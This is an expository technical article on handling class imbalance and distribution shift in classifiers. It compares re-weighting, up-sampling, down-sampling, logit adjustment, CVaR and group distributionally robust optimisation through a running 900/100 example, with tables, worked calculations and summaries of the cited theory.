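# Re-weighting, up-sampling and worst-case training when test data differ from training data

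## Imbalanced training data and the three remedies

In machine learning, class imbalance means that a training set has far fewer examples of some categories than of others. It matters for classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to give each new input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "healthy" or "diseased". Fraudulent payments, rare diseases and toxic comments each make up a small part of the records used to train classifiers. A classifier can score well on those records overall and still miss most of the rare cases. The problem gets worse when the classifier is later tested or used on data with a different mix of categories.

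Researchers use three kinds of remedy for imbalanced training data. Re-weighting multiplies the loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) by a factor that is larger for rare examples. Re-sampling either draws rare examples more often (up-sampling) or discards some of the common ones (down-sampling). Worst-case training minimises the loss under whichever mix of classes or groups, from a chosen set of mixes, makes the loss highest. The remedies differ in how much a practitioner must know in advance about the mix in the data on which the model will be tested or used.

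### 900 As and 100 Bs

A training set of 1,000 examples might have 900 of class A and 100 of class B, while the test set has 500 of each. The training set's imbalance ratio, the size of its largest class divided by the size of its smallest, is then 9.

A classifier that answers A every time is right on 900 of the 1,000 training examples and would score about 90% on new data with the same mix. On the test set it scores 50% because it gets every B wrong.

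Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does little to prevent this because it selects the model with the lowest unweighted average loss over the training examples. If L_A and L_B are the average losses on classes A and B, the overall average is 0.9 × L_A + 0.1 × L_B. Reducing L_A therefore lowers the overall average nine times as much as reducing L_B by the same amount.

The always-A classifier is an extreme case, since real inputs usually carry some information about their class. Suppose a pattern is four times as common among Bs as among As. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a training example with this pattern is a B are 4 × 100/900, or 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. A well-fitted model therefore predicts A. In the balanced test set, the odds are 4 to 1, so B is the right answer 80% of the time. If a pattern is 100 times as common among Bs, B is the more likely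 class in both sets. In a model that estimates these probabilities well, the imbalance therefore causes errors mainly on ambiguous inputs.

### Label shift and group shift

The move from 900/100 to an even split is a label shift, in which the class shares change between training and test but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. In the notation of *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not, where x is the input and y the class. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives a medical example in which a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same, so a classifier trained when the disease was rarer underestimates the number of cases. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input does not, so the 31% above would still be right.

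Class imbalance is a property of the training data alone. It becomes a distribution shift when the model is evaluated on a different class mix. Xia and Klusowski (2026) make this explicit in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* by treating the problem as a label shift from an imbalanced source to a balanced target.

Group shift is a change in the shares of known groups, where a group is often a class combined with some attribute, such as the background of a photograph. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the training distribution as a mixture Σ α_g P_g and the test distribution as Σ β_g P_g, so only the weights differ. If each group is a class, group shift is label shift.

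The best-known example is Waterbirds, an image set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so the background predicts the label well in training. This correlation is spurious because it fails when the mix of birds and backgrounds changes. Groups can also be very unequal in size when the classes are balanced. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, has three classes of nearly equal size, but only 1,521 of its 206,175 training pairs are entailments (the first sentence implies the second) with a negation word in the second sentence.

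Suppose the 1,000 examples are photographs, with 855 As on land and 45 on water, and 95 Bs on water and 5 on land. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of each class but wrong on every A on water and every B on land.

That classifier shows why one score is not enough. Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, which the Python library scikit-learn computes with *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score*. It equals plain accuracy on a test set with the same number of examples per class. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. On data like the training set, the always-A classifier has 90% plain accuracy and 50% balanced accuracy. The background classifier has 95% on both, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

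### Re-weighting, up-sampling and down-sampling

Re-weighting gives each example a weight equal to its class's share of the test data divided by its share of the training data. If the training data have 900 As and 100 Bs and the test mix is even, each A gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and each B gets 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each class has a total weight of 500. The "balanced" option of scikit-learn's *sklearn.utils.class_weight.compute_class_weight* gives the same weights from the formula n / (number of classes × class count), which is correct only for an even test mix. For a test mix of 70% A and 30% B, the weights would be 0.778 and 3.

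The best model depends only on the ratio between the weights. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the rare class's loss by the imbalance ratio and leaves the common class alone, which gives weights of 9 and 1 on this data. The ratio is the same as with 5 and 0.556, but the whole loss is 1.8 times larger, which can affect an optimiser with a fixed step size. Some practitioners weight the rare class less strongly by dividing each loss by the square root of the class size, so that a B counts three times as much as an A.

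Up-sampling leaves the loss unchanged and draws each class half the time. Over 1,000 draws, each B comes up five times on average and each A 0.556 times, which matches the weights. The two methods have the same expected loss, though they can produce different networks in practice. Another version, included in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (2026), redraws Bs at random until there are as many as there are As, 900 of each. SMOTE, a related method, creates artificial Bs by interpolating between a real B and its nearest neighbours. Xia and Klusowski's analysis favours plain repetition over SMOTE in moderately high dimensions, because the error in SMOTE's estimate of the rare class does more harm.

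Down-sampling keeps all 100 Bs and a random 100 As. Training takes much less compute and no B appears more than once per pass, but this method discards the other 800 As.

If the practitioner balances only by class, these steps leave the backgrounds unbalanced. After class-balanced down-sampling, about 95 of the 100 remaining As are still on land and 95 of the 100 Bs are on water, so the background is as good a clue as before. Balancing the four combinations of class and background removes the clue, but small groups lead to very large weights or very little remaining data. Re-weighting gives each of the five Bs on land a weight of 250/5 = 50, against 0.29 for each A on land. Down-sampling to equal groups leaves five photographs of each kind, 20 in all.

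### Worst-case training

Re-weighting and re-sampling aim at a single mix of test data. Worst-case training, usually called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), instead minimises the largest expected loss over an uncertainty set, the set of test distributions the training should guard against. The choice of set almost entirely defines the method, and two such choices matter most.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. It equals the largest expected loss over all distributions Q that make no example more than 1/α times as likely as it is under the training distribution P (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019, *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*). With α = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, CVaR is the average of the 100 largest losses. Setting α = 1 gives average-loss training, and letting α shrink towards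 zero leaves only the single worst example.

In the running data, an even split makes each B 5 times as likely as before, so the set contains it only if 1/α is at least 5, meaning α is at most 0.2. With α = 0.5, the set contains no mix with more than 20% Bs, so the model has no guarantee for the even test set. With α = 0.1, the set includes a test set of only Bs, but also one made up of the 100 blurriest or most badly mislabelled photographs of either class, which nobody expects to encounter. Sagawa and colleagues give this as the drawback of very general sets, which can produce "overly pessimistic" models.

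Group DRO is an alternative whose uncertainty set is all mixtures of known groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when the mixture contains only that group. Minimising the worst-case loss over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimising the loss of the worst group. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and scales each model update by the weight of the example's group. Unlike the fixed re-weighting values of 5 and 0.556, these weights change throughout training.

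A simple case shows how the objectives differ. Suppose the inputs carry no information about the class, so a model can only output the same probability of A for every input. The table gives the log loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class) for two such models on the 900/100 data, with the two classes as the groups.

| Objective | Model with P(A) = 0.9 | Model with P(A) = 0.5 |
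|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Re-weighted to an even split | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.693 |
| Group DRO | 2.303 | 0.693 |

Average-loss training selects the 0.9 model, and all three remedies select the 0.5 model. If the test mix is 900/100 after all, the 0.5 model has an average loss of 0.693, more than double the 0.9 model's 0.325.

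The remedies give the same result here because neither class is harder than the other. Suppose instead that one model has losses of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B, and another has 0.55 on both. Re-weighting to an even split selects the first model because its average loss is lower (0.5 against 0.55), while group DRO selects the second because its maximum loss is lower (0.55 against 0.8).

### What a practitioner must know beforehand

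| Method | Required knowledge | On the 900/100 data |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | None, if the test mix matches the training mix | Suits a 90/10 test mix |
| Re-weighting, up-sampling or down-sampling by class | Class labels and the test mix | Even split: weights 5 and 0.556, or the equivalent sampling |
| The same methods by group | A group label for every training example, and the test mix of groups | Four groups, each a quarter of the total |
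| CVaR | The size of the uncertainty set, α | α of 0.2 or less to cover the even split |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Two classes or four groups, no mix |

Zhai's doctoral thesis, *Contextures* (2025), makes the same distinction between importance weighting, which presupposes a known test distribution, and DRO, the usual choice when the test distribution is unknown. But choosing α also requires some knowledge of the test distribution, because α determines how much more common any kind of example could become. Group labels require a different kind of knowledge, since whoever defines the groups has to guess which attribute will cause trouble. The method of Sagawa and colleagues needs these labels only during training.

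Many experiments assume an even test mix, so the assumption is easy to overlook. According to *DirMixE* (2024), most studies of long-tailed data (many classes, a few of them large and most of them small) train on the skewed data and test on a balanced set, although in practice the test mix is typically unknown and can change over time. Curi and colleagues call the knowledge that a test set is balanced "privileged information". The term can also cover any other knowledge of the test mix, or any test-like labelled data, that a learner would not normally have. One example is a small labelled validation set with the test mix, even if it is used only to choose between finished models.

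Rebalancing for the wrong test mix can lower accuracy. For example, if rebalancing yields a classifier that is right on 80% of As and 80% of Bs, it scores 80% on the evenly split test set, compared with 50% for always answering A. On 1,000 new examples with the original mix of 900 As and 100 Bs, it still scores 80%, but always answering A scores 90%. Only 80 of the 260 examples it labels B are actually Bs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed B is compared with a false alarm, which no training method can determine.

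### The same names for different methods

The literature uses these names inconsistently, as LaBonte and colleagues complain. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) use "reweighting" for a method that changes the probability of drawing each example and leaves the loss unaltered. Sagawa and colleagues compare group DRO with "upweighting", which they define by a formula with weights on the loss but implement by drawing from each group with equal probability. The "weights" in WeightedRandomSampler, a tool in the deep-learning library PyTorch, are also drawing probabilities.

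| Source | Name in the source | What the method does | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idrissi and colleagues | Reweighting | Draws classes or groups equally often | Up-sampling |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Subsampling | Discards examples from large classes or groups | Down-sampling |
| Sagawa and colleagues, experiments | Upweighting | Draws groups equally often | Up-sampling |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Upweighting | Multiplies the loss | Re-weighting |
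| LaBonte and colleagues | Subsetting | Discards examples from large classes | Down-sampling |
| *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) | Resampling | Adds rare examples or removes common ones | Up-sampling or down-sampling |
| *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) | Re-sampling | Discards examples until classes or groups are equal | Down-sampling |

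Idrissi and colleagues report favourable results for "reweighting", but the method they tested was up-sampling. The "upweighting" that group DRO beat in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments was also up-sampling. From here on, re-weighting means multiplying an example's loss by a factor without changing how often training draws the example. Up-sampling means drawing rare examples more often with an unchanged loss, and down-sampling means discarding common examples before training starts.

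## Theory with unlimited data: what each method aims at

With unlimited data there is no sampling noise, so the best model under each method depends only on the objective that method minimises. Re-weighting, up-sampling and down-sampling then have the same optimum. Worst-case training, however, can select a model that is a poor choice for most of the data mixes likely to occur at test time.

### The importance-weighting identity

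Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution, with densities p and q over pairs of an input x and a class y. Multiplying and dividing by p(x,y) turns the average test loss into a weighted average over the training distribution:

E_Q[loss] = Σ q(x,y) × loss = Σ p(x,y) × [q(x,y) / p(x,y)] × loss = E_P[w × loss], where w = q(x,y) / p(x,y).

The identity holds for any model and any loss. It requires only that p is positive wherever q is, because no weight can make up for a kind of example that never occurs in training.

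Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed, so p(x|y) appears in both densities and cancels. The weight is then w = q(y) / p(y), which gives the earlier weights of 5 and 0.556. Under group shift, the distribution within each group cancels in the same way, and the weight is the ratio of the group's test share to its training share. A model with an average loss of 0.2 on As and 0.8 on Bs has a plain training average of 0.26. Its weighted average is 0.9 × 0.556 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which equals its average loss on an even test set.

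Up-sampling has the same objective but uses no weights. It draws class y with probability q(y) and then a random example of that class, so it draws a pair (x,y) with probability q(y) × p(x|y), which is q(x,y). Down-sampling keeps every B example and one in nine A examples, and the remaining data also have density q. All three methods therefore minimise the same function of the model's parameters and have the same optimum, whether the model is a straight line or a deep network. Any difference between them in practice must come from limited data or from the optimiser.

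Conversely, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, training on P with weights w amounts to average-loss training on a distribution proportional to w × P. A practitioner who chooses weights by rule of thumb is therefore still optimizing for a particular test mix. For example, square-root weighting on the 900/100 data is the right objective for a test set with 25% Bs.

Rebalancing also changes a model's predicted probabilities. *Class flipping for uplift modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effect estimation on imbalanced RCT data* (Rudaś and Jaroszewicz, 2024) gives the formula for down-sampling. If a fraction k of the common class is kept, the probability of that class changes from p₀ to k p₀ / (1 − p₀ + k p₀). In the 900/100 data, an input with a pattern four times as common among Bs as among As has a 69% chance of being an A. With k = 1/9 this falls to 20%, which is correct for an even mix.

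Dropping examples of the common class distorts the predicted probabilities, which is a serious problem for anyone who needs the original probabilities, and especially the difference between two of them. Suppose a shop wants to know how much an advert raises each customer's chance of buying, and drops eight of every nine non-buyers from its data. An advert that raises the chance from 10% to 20% now appears to raise it from 50% to 69%, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% appears to raise it from 90% to 93%. The true effect is ten percentage points in both cases. If the model reports the two probabilities separately, the shop can correct them by dividing the odds of buying by 9, but it can't do this if the model outputs only the difference. Rudaś and Jaroszewicz propose relabelling a random share of the common class instead of deleting it, which shrinks every difference by the same known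 factor.

### Correcting the odds after training

When the test mix is known, a practitioner can leave the training alone and correct the model's output. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A for an input x are the ratio p(x|B) / p(x|A) times the ratio of the class shares. Only the class shares change under label shift, so

test odds given x = training odds given x × (test odds of B) / (training odds of B).

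In the 900/100 data, the odds of B are 1 to 9. In an even test mix they are 1 to 1, so the correction multiplies the odds of B in every prediction by 9. An input with the pattern above has training odds of 4 to 9, which become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of B. For a test mix of 70% A and 30% B, the multiplier is (3/7) / (1/9) = 3.86, and the same input has a 63% chance of being a B. The model should answer B when its uncorrected probability of B exceeds 10% for the even mix, or 20.6% for the 70/30 mix.

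With more than two classes, the rule is to multiply each class's probability by its test share over its training share, then rescale the results to sum to one. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) starts from this formula. Neural networks output logits, which are unnormalised log probabilities, so the multiplication becomes an addition, and the method is usually called logit adjustment. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions for an even test mix. One subtracts the logarithm of each class's training share from its logit after ordinary training. The other adds the logarithm to the logit inside the training loss and leaves it out at test time. With the second version on the 900/100 data, the network must score B above A by an extra log 9, about 2.2, on a B example to get the same loss as without the adjustment.

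Menon and colleagues prove that both versions are Fisher consistent for the balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy), meaning that a model that minimises the expected loss also has the lowest possible balanced error. The ordinary re-weighted loss is also consistent, as a special case of their theorem. Some popular alternatives are not, including one that divides each class's logit by a power of the class's training share or of the norm of its weights. If a rare class has a negative logit and another class has a positive one, this division can never give the rare class the highest logit.

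With correction after training, one trained model can serve any number of test mixes, but the method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true training probabilities. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) states this condition explicitly. Suppose a pattern is twice as common among Bs as among As. The true training odds of B are 2 to 9, and the correction multiplies them by 9 to give 2 to 1. An overconfident network whose logits are all twice too large would give odds of 4 to 81, which the correction raises only to 4 to 9, so the network wrongly answers A. Menon and colleagues handle this with a tuning parameter τ that scales the correction. Setting τ = 2 here multiplies the odds by 81, which restores the right answer, although the resulting 80% probability of B is still too high.

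The other assumption is label shift, meaning that the inputs within each class have the same distribution in training and test. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) shows that when this fails, the correction needs an extra factor for each class, the input's density within that class at test divided by its density within that class in training. If 5% of the Bs are on land in training and half are in the test set, the factor for a B on land is 10, and no adjustment based on class shares includes it.

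Even with unlimited data, correcting the odds and re-weighting can give different models if the model family is too simple to represent the true probabilities. Average-loss training then approximates those probabilities best where the training data are dense, and multiplying the odds afterwards does not change where the approximation is best.

### The distributions inside a CVaR uncertainty set

All of this assumes that the test mix is known. CVaR assumes only that the density ratio q(x,y) / p(x,y) is at most 1/α. On the 900/100 data with α = 0.2, the even class mix just meets this cap, since its ratio for the minority class is 5. The worst case puts all its weight on the 200 examples with the highest losses.

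The difficulty is that the set contains more than the even mix. At α = 0.2, a distribution in the set can give the 100 Bs at most half the probability, as the even mix does. The even mix spreads the other half over all 900 As, but the set also allows a distribution that puts it all on the 100 As the model handles worst. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.8 on every B, 1.1 on 100 blurred or mislabelled As, and 0.0875 on the other 800 As. Its average loss is 0.2 on As and 0.5 on the even mix. Its CVaR is the average over the 100 bad As and the 100 Bs, which is 0.95. Minimising CVaR would therefore focus training heavily on those 100 bad photographs, to prepare for a test set in which they make up half the examples.

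Curi and colleagues write CVaR equivalently as the minimum over a threshold t of t + (1/α) × E_P[max(0, loss − t)]. In the example the best t is 0.8, and the formula again gives 0.8 + 5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.95. Examples with losses below t contribute nothing to the gradient, which determines how training changes the model, so the 800 easy As have no influence at that point. CVaR training therefore minimizes the average of a truncated loss.

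Some methods aim to keep the protection of worst-case training while excluding implausible distributions. According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), outliers tend to dominate the worst case, so a method called DORO discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a related idea, probabilistically robust learning, which ignores the worst fraction of the possible perturbations of an input. On imbalanced data, however, discarding high-loss examples can remove valid examples of a rare class B, because a model that has learned little about Bs has high losses on them too, and the rule cannot distinguish a rare B from a mislabelled A.

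### A worst case over class mixes: three models

Group DRO lets only the shares of known groups change, which rules out strange selections of individual photographs, but it can still be too pessimistic about those shares. Suppose a practitioner uses the error rate as the loss and can choose between three trained models, each named after its percentage error rates on groups A and B.

| Model | Error on A | Error on B | 90/10 test mix | Even test mix | Worst class |
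|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 1% | 30% | 3.9% | 15.5% | 30% |
| 8/12 | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 10% | 12% |
| 11/11 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Worst-case training over the two classes selects the 11/11 model, because its highest class error is the lowest of the three. On a test set with equal numbers of As and Bs, the 8/12 model has a lower error rate, 10% against 11%. If b is the share of Bs in the test set, the error rates of the 1/30, 8/12 and 11/11 models are 1 + 29b, 8 + 4b and 11 per cent. The 1/30 model is best when b is below 28%, the 8/12 model is best between 28% and 75%, and the 11/11 model is best only above 75%.

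So 11/11 makes the fewest errors only if the rare class, 10% of the training data, grows to more than three quarters of the test data. With the original mix, it makes nearly three times as many errors as 1/30, but its error rate cannot exceed 11% whatever the mix. That guarantee may be worth having if the test data will be almost all Bs, or if a high error rate on either class is unacceptable in itself, as it can be when the classes are groups of people. For a practitioner who only wants to cover a moderate shift, 11/11 is a poor choice. Someone who knows that Bs will never exceed 60% of the test data can take the worst case over that range alone. The worst error rates of 1/30, 8/12 and 11/11 are then 18.4%, 10.4% and 11%, so 8/12 is the best choice.

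### When a worst-case solution is also a re-weighted average

The 11/11 model is the best on average for any test mix with more than 75% Bs. Worst-case training therefore gave the same result as re-weighting to, say, 80% Bs would have. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, examine how generally this holds.

Their first theorem concerns a finite set of distributions, such as one per group, with differentiable average losses. At any local minimum of the worst-case loss, some mixture of the distributions has an average loss with zero gradient. Otherwise, some small change to the parameters would lower the loss on every distribution at once, and therefore the worst-case loss, so the point would not be a local minimum. The result extends to infinite sets under a technical condition that always holds if the examples lie in a bounded range,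 as pixel values do.

If the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, as in logistic regression), every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Worst-case training is then equivalent to average-loss training on suitably re-weighted data. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this result and note that the right weights depend on the worst-case solution itself, so finding them is no easier than solving the worst-case problem.

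The equivalence can fail when losses are non-convex, as they are for deep networks. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter w and two group losses, tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), each with a tiny quadratic term added so that it has a minimum. The larger of the two losses is smallest at w = 0, where both are about 0.76. But the evenly weighted average has a local maximum there. Moving to w = −2 changes the losses to about −0.76 and 0.995 and lowers the average to 0.12, so minimizing the average leads to a low loss on one group and a high loss on the other. In a similar example by Sagawa and colleagues, the worst-case solution has a maximum loss of 0.6, while minimizing the weighted average gives a maximum loss of 1.0 for every choice of weights.

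The same failure can occur when choosing among finished models. Suppose three models have error rates on the two classes of 1%/30%, 30%/1% and 20%/20%. Worst-case training selects the 20%/20% model. But for any class mix, one of the other two has a lower average error, so no re-weighting selects the 20%/20% model. Choosing between the other two by coin toss for each input would give an expected error of 15.5% on both classes, which is better than 20%/20% even in the worst case. This gap disappears if the loss is convex in the parameters, because averaging the parameters of two models then gives a loss on each group no higher than the average of their losses.

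Słowik and Bottou think the non-convex failure is rare in large networks, because networks in training tend to settle where the loss is nearly flat apart from a few upward-curving directions, and because large models can often do well on all groups at once. They add that common worst-case algorithms repeatedly train on a mixture and adjust its weights, so they would not find a solution that is a maximum of the mixture's loss. They say a definitive statement needs more evidence. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) notes that most theoretical guarantees for DRO still cover only convex problems.

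### Groups that are harder than others

The plain worst-case objective assumes that all groups are about equally difficult. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group whose photographs come from bad cameras. This group will have the highest loss whatever the model does, so training optimises for it alone and may make performance on every other group nearly as bad to achieve small gains on this one.

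Their remedy is to subtract a calibration constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum. A natural choice is the lowest loss a model could reach if trained for that group alone. Among the three models in the table, the lowest errors are 1% on A and 11% on B. Subtracting these leaves the 1/30 model with excess errors of 0 and 19 points, the 8/12 model with 7 and 1, and the 11/11 model with 10 and 0. The smallest maximum is 7, so the calibrated objective selects the 8/12 model.

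The calibration constants can matter as much as the data. In a converse theorem, Słowik and Bottou prove that any local minimum of a re-weighted average loss is also a local minimum of a calibrated worst-case problem whose constants are that model's own group losses. If a nearby model did better on this worst-case problem, it would have a lower loss on every group and therefore a lower re-weighted average. A practitioner who picks the constants is in effect deciding which trade-off between groups is acceptable, and the theory does not establish whether that decision is right.

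They recommend first finding the best performance that the chosen model type can reach on each group separately. If this is unacceptable for some group, worst-case training cannot fix it, and the effort should go into better data or a better model for that group. If all the results are acceptable, the practitioner can use them as the constants, deploy the model on trial, and look among its worst errors for a group that nobody had thought of.

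In one example of this trade-off, a simple linear classifier trained on average loss gets 97% of the majority group and 58% of the minority right, while one trained on worst-case loss gets 83% and 82%. At these accuracies, the worst-case model has the higher overall accuracy only if the minority makes up more than about 37% of the test data. Below that share, the argument for worst-case training has to rest on fairness to the minority.

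### Why DRO over a divergence ball can return the ordinary classifier

If the test groups are unknown, a common choice of uncertainty set is a divergence ball, which contains every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. The distance is an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The CVaR set is closely related. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) give three theorems, each with its own assumptions, showing that training against such a ball can produce the same classifier as ordinary training.

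The simplest case uses the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The worst distribution in the ball moves as much probability as it can from right answers to wrong ones. How much it can move depends on the total share of wrong answers, not on which examples are wrong. A model with a lower error rate on the training distribution therefore also has a lower worst-case error, as long as that worst-case error is below 100%. All models with a worst-case error of 100% rank equally under this criterion.

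*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the zero–one CVaR of a deterministic classifier is its error rate divided by α, capped at 1. On the 900/100 data, the 1/30 model makes 9 errors on As and 30 on Bs. At α = 0.2, the worst 200 examples include all 39 errors, so the CVaR is 19.5%. The 8/12 model makes 84 errors and has a CVaR of 42%, and the 11/11 model makes 110 and has a CVaR of 55%. CVaR therefore selects 1/30, as average-loss training does, even though the even mix is in the uncertainty set and 1/30 is the worst of the three models on that mix. Group DRO errs in the opposite direction by choosing 11/11, so neither method finds 8/12, the best model on an even test set.

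Real training replaces the zero–one loss with a smooth substitute such as the log loss. The second theorem of Hu and colleagues covers common smooth losses, under the strong assumptions that the model can represent any function, the learner knows the exact training distribution, and the divergence comes from a differentiable function. Then the worst-case solution predicts the same classes as the best ordinary classifier for the training distribution, at least wherever the worst-case distribution puts any probability.

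The pattern with training odds of 4 to 9 shows why. If the model leaned towards B for these inputs, the As among them would have higher losses than the Bs. The worst-case weights would then be larger for the As, which are already more numerous, and training on the weighted data would push the model back towards A. If the model leans towards A, the weights are larger for the Bs, but they can move the model's probability no further than 50%. Re-weighting for an even mix gives every B nine times the weight of an A, regardless of its loss. This raises the probability of B from 31% to 80% and changes the predicted class. Including the even mix in DRO's uncertainty set is not enough to produce this change.

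The third theorem drops the assumptions of unlimited flexibility and exact knowledge of the distribution. It applies to models with a single numerical output, including neural networks. Any point where worst-case training can stop is also a point where average-loss training with a steeper loss can stop. A steeper loss has its slope multiplied by a factor that never falls as the loss rises, so examples the model gets badly wrong have more influence. The truncated loss in the CVaR formula works the same way, with a factor of zero below the threshold and 1/α above it. If the original loss is convex, then under a mild condition ordinary training with the steeper loss still aims at the best classifier for the training distribution, but it is more sensitive to outliers.

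Two losses with the same ideal classifier can still produce different classifiers when the model is too simple to represent the ideal one. With a linear model on real data, DRO over a ball can change the predictions. The theorems show only that nothing in the method directs this change towards the rare class.

*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the zero–one result to many other objectives, including quantiles of the loss and "tilted" training, in which an example's influence grows exponentially with its loss. For two-class problems only, the paper also gives conditions under which tilted training with a smooth loss leads to the classifier with the lowest ordinary error.

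Zhai and colleagues avoid this result by allowing randomness. They give the case of five classifiers that are each 90% accurate and make their errors on different examples, so at least four of the five are right on every example. Each one alone has a CVaR of 100% at α = 0.1. Picking one of the five at random for each input keeps the average accuracy at 90% but cuts the CVaR to 20%, because no example has more than a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer. The method spreads the same number of errors over more examples, which does not necessarily reduce errors on Bs when Bs become common.

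### Restricting the shift to known groups

Hu and colleagues blame the size of the ball, in which each example's weight can change independently. Their alternative lets only the shares of user-defined groups change and limits how far they can move. Group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues use it, removes that limit and allows any mixture of the groups.

The limit on KL divergence affects which of the three models does best in the worst case. Hu and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 in their experiments. Applied to the class shares of the 900/100 data, it allows Bs to make up just over 49% of the test set. At that share, the error rates are 15.4% for the 1/30 model, 10.0% for 8/12 and 11% for 11/11, so 8/12 has the lowest worst-case error within the limit.

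Hu and colleagues compared the approaches on eight datasets, using linear classifiers and 50 random train/test splits. The table gives results for five of the datasets, with classes as the groups. "Worst mix" is the highest error rate over the class mixes within the limit. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Ordinary error: average loss | Ordinary error: ball DRO | Ordinary error: class-mix DRO | Worst mix: average loss | Worst mix: ball DRO | Worst mix: class-mix DRO |
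|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

DRO over the ball had a higher ordinary error than average-loss training on all eight datasets, and a lower worst-mix error on only two, letter and blood. DRO over class mixes lowered the worst-mix error on seven of the eight. It also raised the ordinary error on seven, including by 11 points on blood and by seven points on satimage, where it did not lower the worst-mix error. The comparison somewhat favours the class-mix method, because the experimenters scored the models with the same groups and limit that this method used in training. A practitioner who guessed the groups or the limit wrongly would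 see a smaller benefit, or none.

The right limit cannot be derived from the training data alone. For this reason, *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calls the set of allowed weights a subjective design choice. Hu and colleagues suggest raising the limit until the loss of ordinary accuracy becomes too large. This shows how much accuracy is lost in exchange for protection, but not how much shift to expect.

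Evidence about the direction of a shift can be more useful than guarding against a wider set of shifts. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation*, study recommender systems that must rank newly uploaded items. They describe three groups of items, one small with a high loss and another growing fast. Group DRO concentrates on the small group, although the growing one will dominate the new items. Their method splits the training data by time and scores each group partly on its current loss and partly on how much an update for that group would help all groups, counting recent periods more heavily. It gives up a strict worst-case guarantee and relies on a forecast, which works better only if the trend continues.

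## Theory with limited data: how far to rebalance

With unlimited data, the test mix alone determines the right weights. With 1,000 examples, the weights also affect how much the trained model varies with which examples are in the training set. Most of that variation comes from the rare class, because there are only 100 Bs however heavily we weight them.

### Effective sample size

Re-weighting the 900/100 data for an even test set gives each B a weight of 5 and each A a weight of 0.556, so one mislabelled B does as much damage as nine mislabelled As. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate the average loss as precisely as the weighted ones do:

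effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and the squared weights sum to 900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25 = 2,778, which gives an effective sample size of 360. The Bs contribute 2,500 of the 2,778. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) gives an equivalent formula, which divides the number of examples by one plus the chi-square divergence between the two distributions, or 2.78 on this data. The calculation assumes that losses vary about equally within each class.

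Down-sampling leaves 100 As and 100 Bs with equal weights, so its effective sample size is 200. In general, for an even test mix, the effective sample size is 4 × A × B / (A + B) with re-weighting and 2 × B with down-sampling, where A and B are the class counts and B is the smaller.

| Training data | Re-weighted | Down-sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 900 As, 100 Bs | 360 | 200 |
| 1,000 As, 100 Bs | 364 | 200 |
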